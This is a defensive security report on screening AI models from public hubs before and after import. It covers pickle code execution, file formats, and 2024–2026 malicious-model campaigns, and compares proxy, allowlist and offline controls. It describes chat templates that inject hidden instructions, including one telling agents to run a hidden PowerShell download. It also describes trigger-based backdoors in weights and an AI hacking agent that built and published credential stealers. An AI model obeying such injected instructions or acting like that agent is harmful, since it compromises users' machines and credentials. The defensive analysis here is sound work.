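# Keeping unverified AI models out of development: blocking before import and detecting afterwards

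## What is in a downloaded model, and how can it do harm?

A public model hub is a website where anyone can publish an AI model and anyone else can download it, usually for free. Developers use hubs because few teams have the data, hardware and money to train a capable model, so they build on one that somebody else trained. The download is a folder of files. Some of those files can run code on the developer's machine, and others shape what the finished product will do, so downloading a model from a stranger is a security decision as well as a technical one. An organisation can block a model before it reaches a developer, or it can check the models it already has for problems. How well either approach works depends a great deal on what is in the folder.

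The largest hub is Hugging Face, owned by a company of the same name. It holds more than 3 million models, and more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it, according to Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced there that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The sale has not gone through. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, which cites a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. On 4 December Nvidia was still aiming to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*. Huang promises to keep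 the platform open to every model builder, so the sale would not by itself reduce the number of models that organisations have to screen.

### One download, file by file

Suppose a developer wants DistilGPT2, a small model that continues a piece of text. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives one line of Python for loading it, `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("distilbert/distilgpt2")`, which uses Transformers, the company's library for loading and running models. The text in quotation marks names a model repository, which is one model's folder on the hub. In this case it is the folder `distilgpt2` in the account `distilbert`. The line doesn't specify which files or which version to fetch, so the library determines both.

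Transformers first downloads the configuration file, a short text file that gives the model's type and dimensions, such as the number of layers. The library uses it to choose the matching program code from its own stock. According to a comment in RubyDoc.info's *Transformers::PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the source code of a Ruby version of the library, requesting this file early also obtains the commit hash, a long identifier for one fixed version, or revision, of the repository. Unless the developer names a revision, the library downloads the newest one, so the same line of code can bring in different files next month. The call accepts a hash, a tag or a branch name, but only a hash pins the download to one exact version, because the repository's owner can move a tag or a branch to other files.

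The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and they make up nearly all of the download. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers loads them from a file in the safetensors format if the repository has one. Otherwise they usually come in an older format, pickle, and the difference between the two matters a lot for security.

A separate call fetches the tokenizer, which is a vocabulary and a set of rules for splitting text into the numbered pieces that the model works on. A model built for conversation also has a chat template, a small script that combines the messages so far into one text and marks who wrote each one. DistilGPT2 doesn't need one. Some repositories also contain Python files. If a model has a new design that Transformers has no code for, its publisher can supply that code alongside the weights. The `trust_remote_code` setting is supposed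 to control whether that code can run, but it has not always blocked code that it should have.

All the downloaded files are saved in a cache folder on the developer's disk. The library builds an empty network with the dimensions given in the configuration, copies the weights into it and returns a model ready for use. The developer probably hasn't looked at any of the files.

### Why opening a pickle can run code

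Pickle is Python's general tool for saving an object from memory to a file and rebuilding it later. Because objects vary so much, a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding its object, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* identifies the dangerous instructions. `GLOBAL` imports a function that already exists on the machine, and `REDUCE` calls that function with arguments that the file supplies. An attacker cannot put a new function into a pickle, but can import Python's built-in `exec` function, which runs text as a program, and pass it a malicious program as text.

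The guide demonstrates this with a harmless payload. It takes a pickle that holds a short message and inserts a command to print a taunt. When Python loads the altered pickle, it prints the taunt and then returns the message intact. A developer who loaded a model file altered in the same way would get a working model and might never notice that the inserted command had run.

Python's manual page for *pickle* warns, "Only unpickle data you trust". The format is still widely used, largely because PyTorch, a leading framework for building models, made it the default for weights. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes pickle's use in major frameworks as pervasive. PyTorch offers a restricted loader that accepts only what weights should need, but it refuses 15% of files on Hugging Face, a figure that *SafePickle* (2026) takes from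 earlier work on a rival loader called PickleBall. *SafePickle*, which proposes a scanner instead, also objects that a restricted loader still opens a file that might be harmful and might get past the restriction.

A safetensors file contains no instructions for the computer to execute. According to Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, its first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is structured text (JSON) that lists the name, number type, shape, and start and end positions of each block of numbers. Everything after the header is raw numbers. A block of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256 has 4,096 entries of two bytes each, so it fills 8,192 bytes, and the loading program copies those bytes into memory. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the header is limited to 100 MB to keep a malformed file from exhausting the machine's memory. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining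 the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the format was the default for distributing models on the hub.

The software that reads a safe format can still have bugs. Trail of Bits (2023) audited the safetensors library and found, among other flaws, that it did not check the stated positions against the total size of the data, and that loosely specified JSON rules could lead two programs to read the same header differently. The audit also found that the utility that converts PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code, because it has to read the old file before writing the new one. An organisation should therefore convert its pickle files on an isolated machine.

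People who run models on their own computers often use another format, GGUF, which packs a whole model into one file. The file starts with the letters GGUF, a version number and two counts, followed by labelled metadata entries, a table with the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and finally the weights. Under the official specification, which Debian distributes with its copy of the ggml software, the metadata can include the tokenizer, the chat template and the licence. Anyone who repackages a popular model as GGUF can therefore change its chat template, and comparing only the weights would not reveal the change.

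### Four kinds of harm, and a legal risk

**Code that runs on loading** can be in a pickle file or in the Python files in a repository. It runs with the developer's permissions, so it can usually read source code, copy passwords and cloud keys, or open a connection that lets an attacker control the machine. It can finish before the model produces any output. However, Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about checks by the security company JFrog, notes that code in a weights file "is not always malicious", so blocking every file that contains code will block some harmless models.

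**The publisher can tell the user to run a harmful script or command.** A repository's documentation page can instruct readers to start an installer or paste a command into a terminal before they use the model. The weights themselves may be a harmless safetensors file copied from a well-known laboratory. Neither a rule about weight formats nor a careful loading library prevents this attack, because the harm is in a script or command that the user runs by hand.

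**A chat template can hide instructions.** Templates can contain conditions, so the writer can have one add a sentence to the conversation only when the user's message includes a certain word. For example, it could add an instruction to recommend a particular download link whenever somebody asks for help installing software. The user sees the question and the answer but not the full text given to the model. A loader can block the template from accessing files or the network, which protects the machine, but the added sentence still reaches the model. Every check on the weights passes because the weights are unchanged.

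**Altered behaviour in the weights.** A publisher can train a model to behave normally until a trigger phrase appears, or retrain a popular model to give false answers on one subject and publish it under a similar name. The safetensors format does not prevent this, because it stores altered weights in the same way as any others. Someone has to test the model to find the change, and a test can miss a trigger that nobody thought to try. The possible damage depends on what the product allows the model to do. A model that only drafts text can mislead readers, while one that can send messages or run commands may take harmful actions it was trained to take.

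An attacker can also combine these methods. In Sleepy Pickle, an attack researched by Trail of Bits and summarised by the security company 8kSec, code in a pickle patches the model's weights and the surrounding program during loading. The changes affect the model's behaviour in memory and leave no obvious malicious program on the disk. Someone who found only the odd behaviour might blame the training, and would have no reason to look for an intruder.

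Licences can cause trouble without any attacker. A model may come with terms that forbid commercial use, or with no terms at all, and a company that builds a product on it can face a claim. The licence entry in a GGUF file is only text typed in by the person who made the file. Nvidia has also warned that possible government restrictions on open-source AI and on models of Chinese origin pose a risk to the Hugging Face business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. If such restrictions came, a company would need to know which of its products contain the affected models, and a scan for malicious code would not show this.

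### What "unverified" means

A model is unverified when nobody in the organisation has established who published it, whether it is intact, what it contains or how it behaves. An unverified model may be harmless, and the term does not imply that its publisher did anything wrong.

These are separate questions, and answering one does little to answer the others. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with a cryptographic key, but its guide to pickle says that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that the file is safe. A matching file hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) shows that the copy is intact, including any harmful code in the original. Checking that a folder holds only safetensors and a plain configuration does not show how the model will respond to a trigger.

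The definition also means that a model is verified only for one organisation and one revision. Hugging Face scans every file that publishers upload, but it describes its lists of safe and unsafe imports as a best effort and leaves the final judgement to the user. An organisation may rely on those scans, but someone there has to decide to do so. When the publisher uploads a new revision, any file that has changed is unverified again.

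### Where a control can act

An organisation can intervene at several points between the line of Python and the finished product. The earliest is the import gate, where it approves or refuses a request for an outside model. It may then hold an approved model in quarantine, an isolated store where security staff or their tools can examine the model before any developer can load it.

| Stage | State of the model | What a control can do | What may already have happened |
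|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Named, but no file has arrived | Refuse by publisher, format, licence or revision | Nothing, unless the user has run a command from the documentation page |
| Quarantine | Files in an isolated store | Compare hashes, scan files, read the template, test behaviour on a sealed machine | As at the request, if the isolation holds |
| Loading | A developer's machine is opening the files | Refuse pickles or limit their imports; refuse repository code | The user may have run a harmful installer |
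| Running | The model is producing output | Watch processes, network traffic and answers; remove the model | Code in the files may have run and stolen keys |

Import is the moment when a model's files become available on a machine where a developer can load them. Prevention stops a harmful model before that moment, and detection finds it afterwards. A restricted loader on the developer's machine falls between the two, because the model has been imported but its code has not yet run.

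A scanner can block malicious models before import or detect them afterwards, with the same rules and the same mistakes in both places. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, a post by a company that sells software for managing packages, gives a command that runs ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, over the folder where Transformers keeps its downloads. Those models have already been imported. If the scanner finds a malicious pickle there, someone may already have opened it, and the security team must find out which machines loaded it and what passwords they held. If the team instead scans a quarantine folder and deletes the file there, it has no incident to investigate.

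A scan of the cache can also find a malicious pickle before it does harm. The pickle does nothing until somebody loads it, and developers download some models that they never load. The team that finds one still needs records of what each machine loaded to establish that nobody loaded it.

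## What attacks have come through public model hubs?

Researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face since at least 2024. Most of the early ones look like attempts to prove that an attack would work. In 2026 attackers began publishing models that steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency, and at least one of them made money.

### The early cases were mostly demonstrations

In early 2024 the security company JFrog was scanning new models on Hugging Face several times a day and had found about 100 that ran harmful code. Most were PyTorch files, which use pickle. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* calls these payloads real but attributes most of the "malicious" code on the hub to researchers and to bug hunters, who earn rewards for reporting security flaws. One payload only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own team had uploaded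 another to show that Hugging Face's scan would miss it.

One of the few payloads that went further was in goober2, a model published by a new user called baller423. It opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to someone else's server, through which that person can type commands on the victim's machine. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near copy of the model came with a note telling people not to download it, so JFrog suspected that researchers were behind this one too. JFrog let a decoy machine full of fake secrets connect to the server to see what the attacker would do, but the connection dropped after a day without a single command. Users complained that a related model was dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog took the complaints as a sign that those users were victims, but a complaint about a file doesn't establish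 that anyone got into their machines.

In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, described two models that also opened reverse shells and that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Their pickle files were broken shortly after the malicious code, but Python works through a pickle in order, so that code would run before the error. The publisher had also compressed the files in a format that PyTorch's standard loader can't open, which would have made it hard to attack an ordinary user. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new technique. It reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed its scanner to handle broken pickles.

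A case from March 2026 is harder to classify. A repository claimed to hold a version of Qwen2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes, while a real one would be hundreds of megabytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The model was downloaded 108 times in the three days it was up, and none of the hub's scanners raised a warning, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). The payload would have worked on a real victim. But the repository belonged to an organisation called LQCTestingSpace, and a single author changed it 12 times in two days, so somebody may still have been experimenting.

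### May 2026: a counterfeit OpenAI model

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, found a counterfeit of it among the top trending models on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's own documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the whole folder and run a script from it to start the model.

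The script printed fake training output to look like a normal loading program while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could therefore change the attack at any time without editing the repository, and someone who read every file there would have found the script but not the malware. On Windows, the command led to a second program that asked for administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus to ignore the payload, and launched an infostealer, a program that stole browser passwords and login cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for remote servers, captured the screen, and sent the data to the attacker. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed silently.

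HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password from another computer. Changing passwords alone might not be enough, because a thief with a stolen login cookie can sometimes get into an account without a password or a second login code.

The counterfeit reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The fake popularity probably helped the attack by putting the page in front of real developers and making it look safe. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people ran the script.

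Hugging Face took the repository down after HiddenLayer reported it. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. The attacker had therefore been active for about two weeks before the counterfeit drew attention. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of the attacker's servers was connected to ValleyRAT, a malware family that researchers attribute to the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox. HiddenLayer says only that a link is possible.

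### October 2026: fake models that mined cryptocurrency

In July an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, but the company saw no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The next large campaign started in September and used ordinary accounts. Researchers at Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven of them, according to Antipov's article for a Russian security news site, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026). This campaign provides the best evidence so far that a malicious model on the hub reached real victims.

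The attacker wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and people who run AI models often have servers full of graphics cards. The attacker disguised the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2 and aimed them at operators who use Xinference and GPUStack, two programs for running models on such servers. If an operator had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the repository's Python code ran before any weights loaded.

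The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever somebody stopped it, and deleted any rival miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version could break out of a container, an isolated environment where operators often run software they don't fully trust, and take over the host server.

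Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. By 28 October `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners on Hugging Face had not flagged it, because they looked for known malware and risky file formats and missed what the Python code did. Hugging Face had blocked the repository by 31 October, when Antipov's article appeared, but a copy under another account was still available.

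Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. The code ran on at least nine machines, probably all in one cluster, which Pluto saw start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Pluto is unlikely to have seen every infection, and its researchers warn that the 28,412 downloads don't show how many servers were infected.

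### 24 November 2026: an AI agent published credential stealers

On 24 November a new account published what it called a tuned version of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta. The files held a credential stealer instead of weights. JFrog discovered the campaign, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes its findings in detail. The attacker had prepared three methods of attack: Python files that ran if the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`, two malicious pickles, and a chat template that tried to escape the restricted environment where Transformers runs templates.

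The code collected passwords and access keys from the settings of the server where it ran, then saved them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. This may be harder to detect through network monitoring than an ordinary stealer, because the data goes to a site that the company's developers probably use every day rather than to an unfamiliar address.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had produced it and published that machine's secrets. The secrets included an API key, a database password and a task list, which showed that the machine was running ARTEX, an AI hacking agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

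Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. This one had no weights file for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Its code searched for folders and databases that appear to belong to one particular model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a specific target.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two were the malicious models, nine were malformed uploads that the agent used for testing, and two, named `loot` and `lootrepo`, were apparently for stolen data. JFrog found nothing from a real victim.

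### Late November 2026: a trojan inside a model file

On 26 November, a security researcher who publishes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a project called Malspark. The next day, Düzgün (2026) reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads between them, in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The title overstates the finding because, as Düzgün explains in the text, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

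The larger campaign came from an account called Mir2k. On 22 November it created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two were for "uncensored" models, altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Such models are popular, and Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 with tags of this kind in July, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). They often come from someone other than the original developer, so people who want one are used to downloading from strangers.

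Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows program of about 11 megabytes hidden after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts the file's header points to, so it ignored the program and the models behaved normally. The attacker also compressed the program in the second file, which removed the byte patterns that a scanner might recognise. At this stage the chat templates were clean, and nothing in either model would have led a user to start the program.

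On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The first version looked for the model in one fixed place. About nine hours later Mir2k replaced it with a version that searched the user's whole profile, presumably because people keep their models in different folders.

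The hidden program, called ollie, is a remote access trojan, which gives an outsider control of the computer. It could read saved passwords from three browsers, but not those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targeted two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, recorded keystrokes and the webcam, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Trying to end its process would crash Windows. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the model files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

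Because of this delay, someone who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it, and an automatic update a day later would have brought in the malicious version. The two Mir2k models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November, but that count includes copies downloaded before the 26th, which contain the trojan but not the instruction that would get people to run it.

The second account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. On 21 and 22 November it published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, which it advertised to people who work in security. Whenever a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack would succeed only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose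 is unknown. The three copies had 482 downloads.

All five models were still online when Düzgün's report came out on 27 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day. The first Mir2k model had therefore been available for at least five days, and had contained the malicious template for at least one of those days. The takedown did not remove copies hosted elsewhere. On 29 November Cornelißen found one of the timdedid files, with an identical hash, in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The file's page showed 173 downloads.

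Researchers at Pillar Security had already shown in July 2025 that a GGUF template could carry hidden instructions. Düzgün then found the technique in real attacks. Neither campaign has a confirmed victim.

### What the numbers leave out

Download counts can overstate the danger because they include downloads by an attacker's bots, by researchers, and by developers who never open the model. The total for Düzgün's five models rose from 2,428 to 2,807 by 28 November, when news of them was already spreading, and some of the later downloads may have come from people investigating the attack. Download counts can also understate the danger because they exclude copies on other sites or on a company's internal servers.

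Counts of malicious models vary even more. Protect AI has reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). JFrog's figure in 2024 was about 100 models, and Düzgün's was five. These totals are compatible because each scan looked for something different. Protect AI's total includes anything suspicious, harmless or not. JFrog counted harmful payloads in two families of model formats, while Düzgün looked for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files. Neither JFrog's search nor Düzgün's would have covered a repository like `qwen2-tiny`, which had a miner in its Python code. A scan of model files also would not reveal that somebody had re-registered a trusted publisher's old name, or that the library used to load the model had a security flaw.

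Five models out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that isn't the chance that a given model is malicious, because the search had limits and Düzgün's scan covered only what was on the hub that day. Hugging Face had already removed the OpenAI counterfeit and disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories, so they weren't in the total.

Some reports of malware on Hugging Face don't involve a malicious model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an attacker who spread malware through a JavaScript package and used the hub to store the malware and the stolen data. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published in December, describes pages that lured people looking for game cheats into installing an infostealer. Counting these cases as malicious models would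 exaggerate the risk of downloading a model.

The known cases probably also include too few careful attackers. Pluto found its first wave through forgotten backup files, and the AI agent published its own passwords within seconds. An attacker who avoided such mistakes could have stayed on the hub longer and might still be there.

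## How can an organisation control every route by which models come in?

A model can enter a company through a developer's laptop, a build server, a rented cloud machine or a server that runs models for customers. The October mining campaign targeted servers that run models, so a gate that covered only laptops would have missed it. A company can place an import gate at the edge of its network, on an internal server that fetches models for everyone, on Hugging Face itself, in a catalogue of approved models, or in the loading software on each machine. These options cover different routes, and some can't distinguish one model from another.

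### Blocking the hub's addresses

The simplest and crudest gate is a firewall rule that blocks connections to Hugging Face. Because web traffic is encrypted, a firewall can normally identify the site but not the page requested. The company can therefore block only all 3 million models or none, unless it decrypts its employees' traffic.

The rule also needs the right host names. A download starts at huggingface.co, but the site then redirects it to a different host that stores the file. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* gives the example of an image with a huggingface.co address that opens from cas-bridge.xethub.hf.co. These storage hosts change. According to *Download via Xet*, a thread on the company's forum, Hugging Face was using cas-bridge for downloads by February 2025, during a move to a new storage system, and added two more hosts in April. It did not publish an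 official list of host names for firewalls until July 2026, and on 16 July it removed cas-bridge from that list as a legacy address.

A company that wants no downloads at all can mostly ignore these changes, because blocking huggingface.co and its short form, hf.co, stops an ordinary download at the first step. The changes matter more to a company that lets one approved server through, since that server can stop receiving files when a new host appears. *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations*, which the data-platform company Cloudera wrote for its customers, has 11 entries for Hugging Face. One covers every address under cloudfront.net, an Amazon delivery network that carries files for many unrelated sites, so allowing it opens the firewall to much more than models.

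### One request through a proxy repository

A proxy repository is an internal server that downloads models from a hub for developers, applies rules to them and keeps copies. JFrog sells one called Artifactory, Cloudsmith and Sonatype sell others, and Pulp is open source. JFrog documents each stage of a request in detail, including how its Curation add-on applies the rules. Suppose a developer at a company with Artifactory and Curation requests DistilGPT2.

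The developer's line of Python stays the same. Someone first sets `HF_ENDPOINT`, an environment variable (a setting that programs read from the machine they run on), to the address of the company's repository. Hugging Face's libraries then send their requests there instead of to the public hub. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* also tells users to raise two time limits to 86,400 seconds (one day). The default is ten seconds, according to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, and if the check for the latest version takes longer, the library uses the copy already on disk. With the default limits, a slow proxy could leave a developer working with an old version without realising it.

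The request carries a token that identifies the developer. The `HF_TOKEN` setting normally holds a Hugging Face token, but here it holds an Artifactory token, so the server can look up the developer and their teams. An administrator can allow anonymous requests instead, but Artifactory then has no address to notify the developer if it refuses the request.

Curation now compares the request with the company's policies. According to JFrog's *Create Policies*, each policy has a single condition, such as a forbidden licence, and applies to the whole company or to chosen repositories, projects or groups of users. Its action is either Block or Dry Run. Dry Run lets the download through but records what the policy would have blocked, so administrators can find out how much work a new policy would disrupt before they enforce it.

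Each blocking policy has a setting for models that JFrog hasn't analysed yet. The policy can either block the model until the data arrives or skip its own check. Most of the malicious models found in 2026 were only days old when researchers reported them, so a company that chose to skip the check could let in similar models. Blocking makes developers wait for harmless new models too.

If no policy blocks the model, Artifactory checks for a saved copy and, if it has none, fetches the model from huggingface.co. It connects with its own Hugging Face token, which JFrog recommends registering in the organisation's name, because a personal token stops working when its owner leaves. Artifactory saves the files under the model's name, the requested revision and the time, and sends them to the developer. The next person who requests the model gets the saved copy, even if the hub is down or the publisher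 has deleted the model. Curation doesn't apply its policies to saved copies unless an administrator turns on two further settings. Cloudsmith's proxy works similarly and stores each commit as a separate version, according to Cloudsmith's *Hugging Face Repository*.

If a policy blocks the model, the server returns a 403 ("forbidden") code, and the developer may see little else. Ford's *JFrog Curation Malicious*, a guide that the carmaker wrote for its own developers, gives the example of a blocked Java package. The build fails with a long error message that ends in "403" and "Forbidden" and gives no reason. To find the reason, the developer has to repeat the request with a separate command or read an email from JFrog, which names the package and the condition it broke and recommends what to do. JFrog also has a command that explains such refusals, but JFrog's *Supported Technologies* lists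 it as not applicable to Hugging Face, so the email matters more for models. JFrog's *General* describes the email as optional, and developers are likely to be confused if their company leaves it off.

Curation records an event for every package it inspects and can send details of each refusal to another program, for example to open a support ticket, according to JFrog's *Features and Capabilities*. A developer who still wants a blocked model can open the log entry and ask for a waiver, a recorded exception to a rule. Samrudh G R's *CURATION* (2026) explains that the owner of every policy that blocked the package has to approve the waiver and set an expiry date, so one rejection keeps the package out.

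Mistakes in the set-up can let packages bypass the policies. Artifactory lets an administrator put several outside sources behind one address. If Curation checks the first source but not the second, a package blocked at the first may still arrive through the second, so JFrog advises having only one connection to each outside source. Curation also has a pass-through mode for audits, which streams files directly to whoever requested them. In that mode, Curation applies only its policies against known malicious packages, not those on licences or security flaws.

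Hugging Face is developing its own proxy, Model Gateway, which companies would run on their own machines. According to Hugging Face, it can block pickle files and models under certain licences, require a scan, and record which employee downloaded what. It is in preview for selected customers.

### Hugging Face's own controls

Hugging Face can also refuse downloads on a company's behalf, with no need for a proxy. The feature, called Content Access Policy, comes with the Enterprise Plus plan, which Hugging Face advertises at $200 per user per month. According to Hugging Face's *Network Security*, administrators first enter the ranges of IP addresses that the company's outgoing traffic uses. They then verify these ranges manually with Hugging Face's engineers, presumably so that nobody can impose rules on another company's network. Finally, they turn on two settings. One makes the organisation's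 own material on the hub accessible only from those addresses, and the other requires anyone visiting Hugging Face from them to log in as a member of the organisation.

From then on, Hugging Face checks each visitor's IP address. Anyone inside the company's ranges has to log in, through the company's own login system if it has connected one, and the policy then determines what they can open. Until they log in, they see a notice in place of every public page. Automated jobs also need an identity, because a build server can't go through a login page. Since June 2026, companies have been able to give these jobs service accounts, which belong to the organisation instead of an employee, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026).

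Administrators can block a whole type of repository (models, datasets, or the small hosted applications called Spaces), everything from one publisher, a single repository, or a combination such as all of one publisher's Spaces. Exceptions listed in a separate field, "Always allowed", override the blocks. Administrators can therefore use the policy as a denylist, blocking only what they name, or as an allowlist, by blocking all models and entering the approved ones as exceptions.

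An allowlist would have stopped the attackers of 2026, who used new or little-known accounts that no administrator could have put on a denylist in advance. But the documented rules match only type and name, not file format, licence or revision, so a company that allows a publisher also allows whatever that publisher uploads next.

By default, a blocked repository disappears completely. The company can instead keep the description and listing pages visible and block only file downloads, the dataset viewer, running Spaces and online use of the model. Developers can then read about a model before they ask for an exception, but they can also copy any harmful command that an attacker has put in the description.

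The procedure's main weakness is that it starts with the IP address. Unless a VPN sends its traffic through the company network, a laptop on home Wi-Fi or a phone connection has an address outside the company's ranges, and its user can download any public model without logging in. The setting that restricts access to company addresses doesn't prevent this, because it protects the organisation's own material and not the public hub. Cloud machines and outside build services have the same problem when their traffic leaves from addresses the company hasn't listed.

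Controlling employees' accounts doesn't close this gap either. Hugging Face's *Managed SSO* describes accounts that the employer creates and deactivates, but suggests that people use a separate, unmanaged account for personal projects. Most public models can also be downloaded without an account.

### Catalogues and offline loading

With a curated catalogue, developers choose from models that somebody has selected in advance. An internal catalogue can be a registry with no connection to the hub. Harness, a software-delivery company, sells a registry in which a request for a model fails if nobody has loaded it. For closed networks, Cloudera supplies a script that downloads models from Hugging Face or Nvidia's catalogue and uploads them to the customer's storage. The machine that runs the script is a natural place to quarantine models, because every model has to pass through it.

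Cloud companies run catalogues too. Microsoft's Foundry offers a selection of models from Hugging Face that changes weekly, according to Hugging Face (2026). The weights are already in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft builds and scans the software that runs them. This saves the customer a lot of work, but scanning the software doesn't show how a model will behave.

Fireworks AI runs open models on its own servers and sends customers only the output. No weights file reaches the developer, so a malicious pickle can't run on the developer's machine, although tampered weights would still affect the product's behaviour. Every model is allowed until an administrator of an Enterprise account changes the default to "deny" and lists the approved ones. The list has room for about 85 rules and applies to everyone on the account. Changes take several minutes to take effect, or up to an hour for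 access keys that have been idle, so a dangerous model may still be usable for a while after an administrator removes it.

Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` to 1 on a machine puts Hugging Face's library in offline mode. The library then makes no calls to the hub, loads only files already in the cache, and reports an error if a file is missing. It also stops checking for newer revisions, so a model can't change without warning. But Hugging Face offers the setting as a convenience for people with slow connections. Anyone who can edit the machine's settings can turn it off, and it doesn't stop downloads through a web browser. Offline mode makes most sense on servers where administrators control the settings and copy in the approved models themselves.

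### Why direct access has to be closed

`HF_ENDPOINT` has the same weakness as offline mode. A program without the setting downloads directly from huggingface.co, and the proxy has no record of it. Johnson, in *Shadow Downloads*, calls this a shadow download and says it can happen for ordinary reasons, such as developers not knowing that the company has a proxy or a tool using the public source by default.

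Evidence on how often this happens comes from Java packages. Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main public source of these packages, and slows down networks that send it too many requests. Some of the affected companies already have a proxy, which should fetch each package only once. Sonatype's *I already have a repository manager* reports that in every such case the company has investigated, the cause was traffic that bypassed the proxy. At one organisation, a group of data-processing machines downloaded the same 1,000 or so packages about 80 million times a week.

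Sonatype's cases show that a company can run a working proxy without knowing that a very large amount of traffic bypasses it. They don't show what share of companies have this problem, because Sonatype, which sells proxies, investigated only networks with enough stray traffic to cause trouble. It says the usual sources include build jobs with default settings, temporary build machines that never received the company's configuration, old projects with the public address written into them, and even security scanners. Model downloads can bypass a proxy in the same way, because Hugging Face's library also uses the public hub by default.

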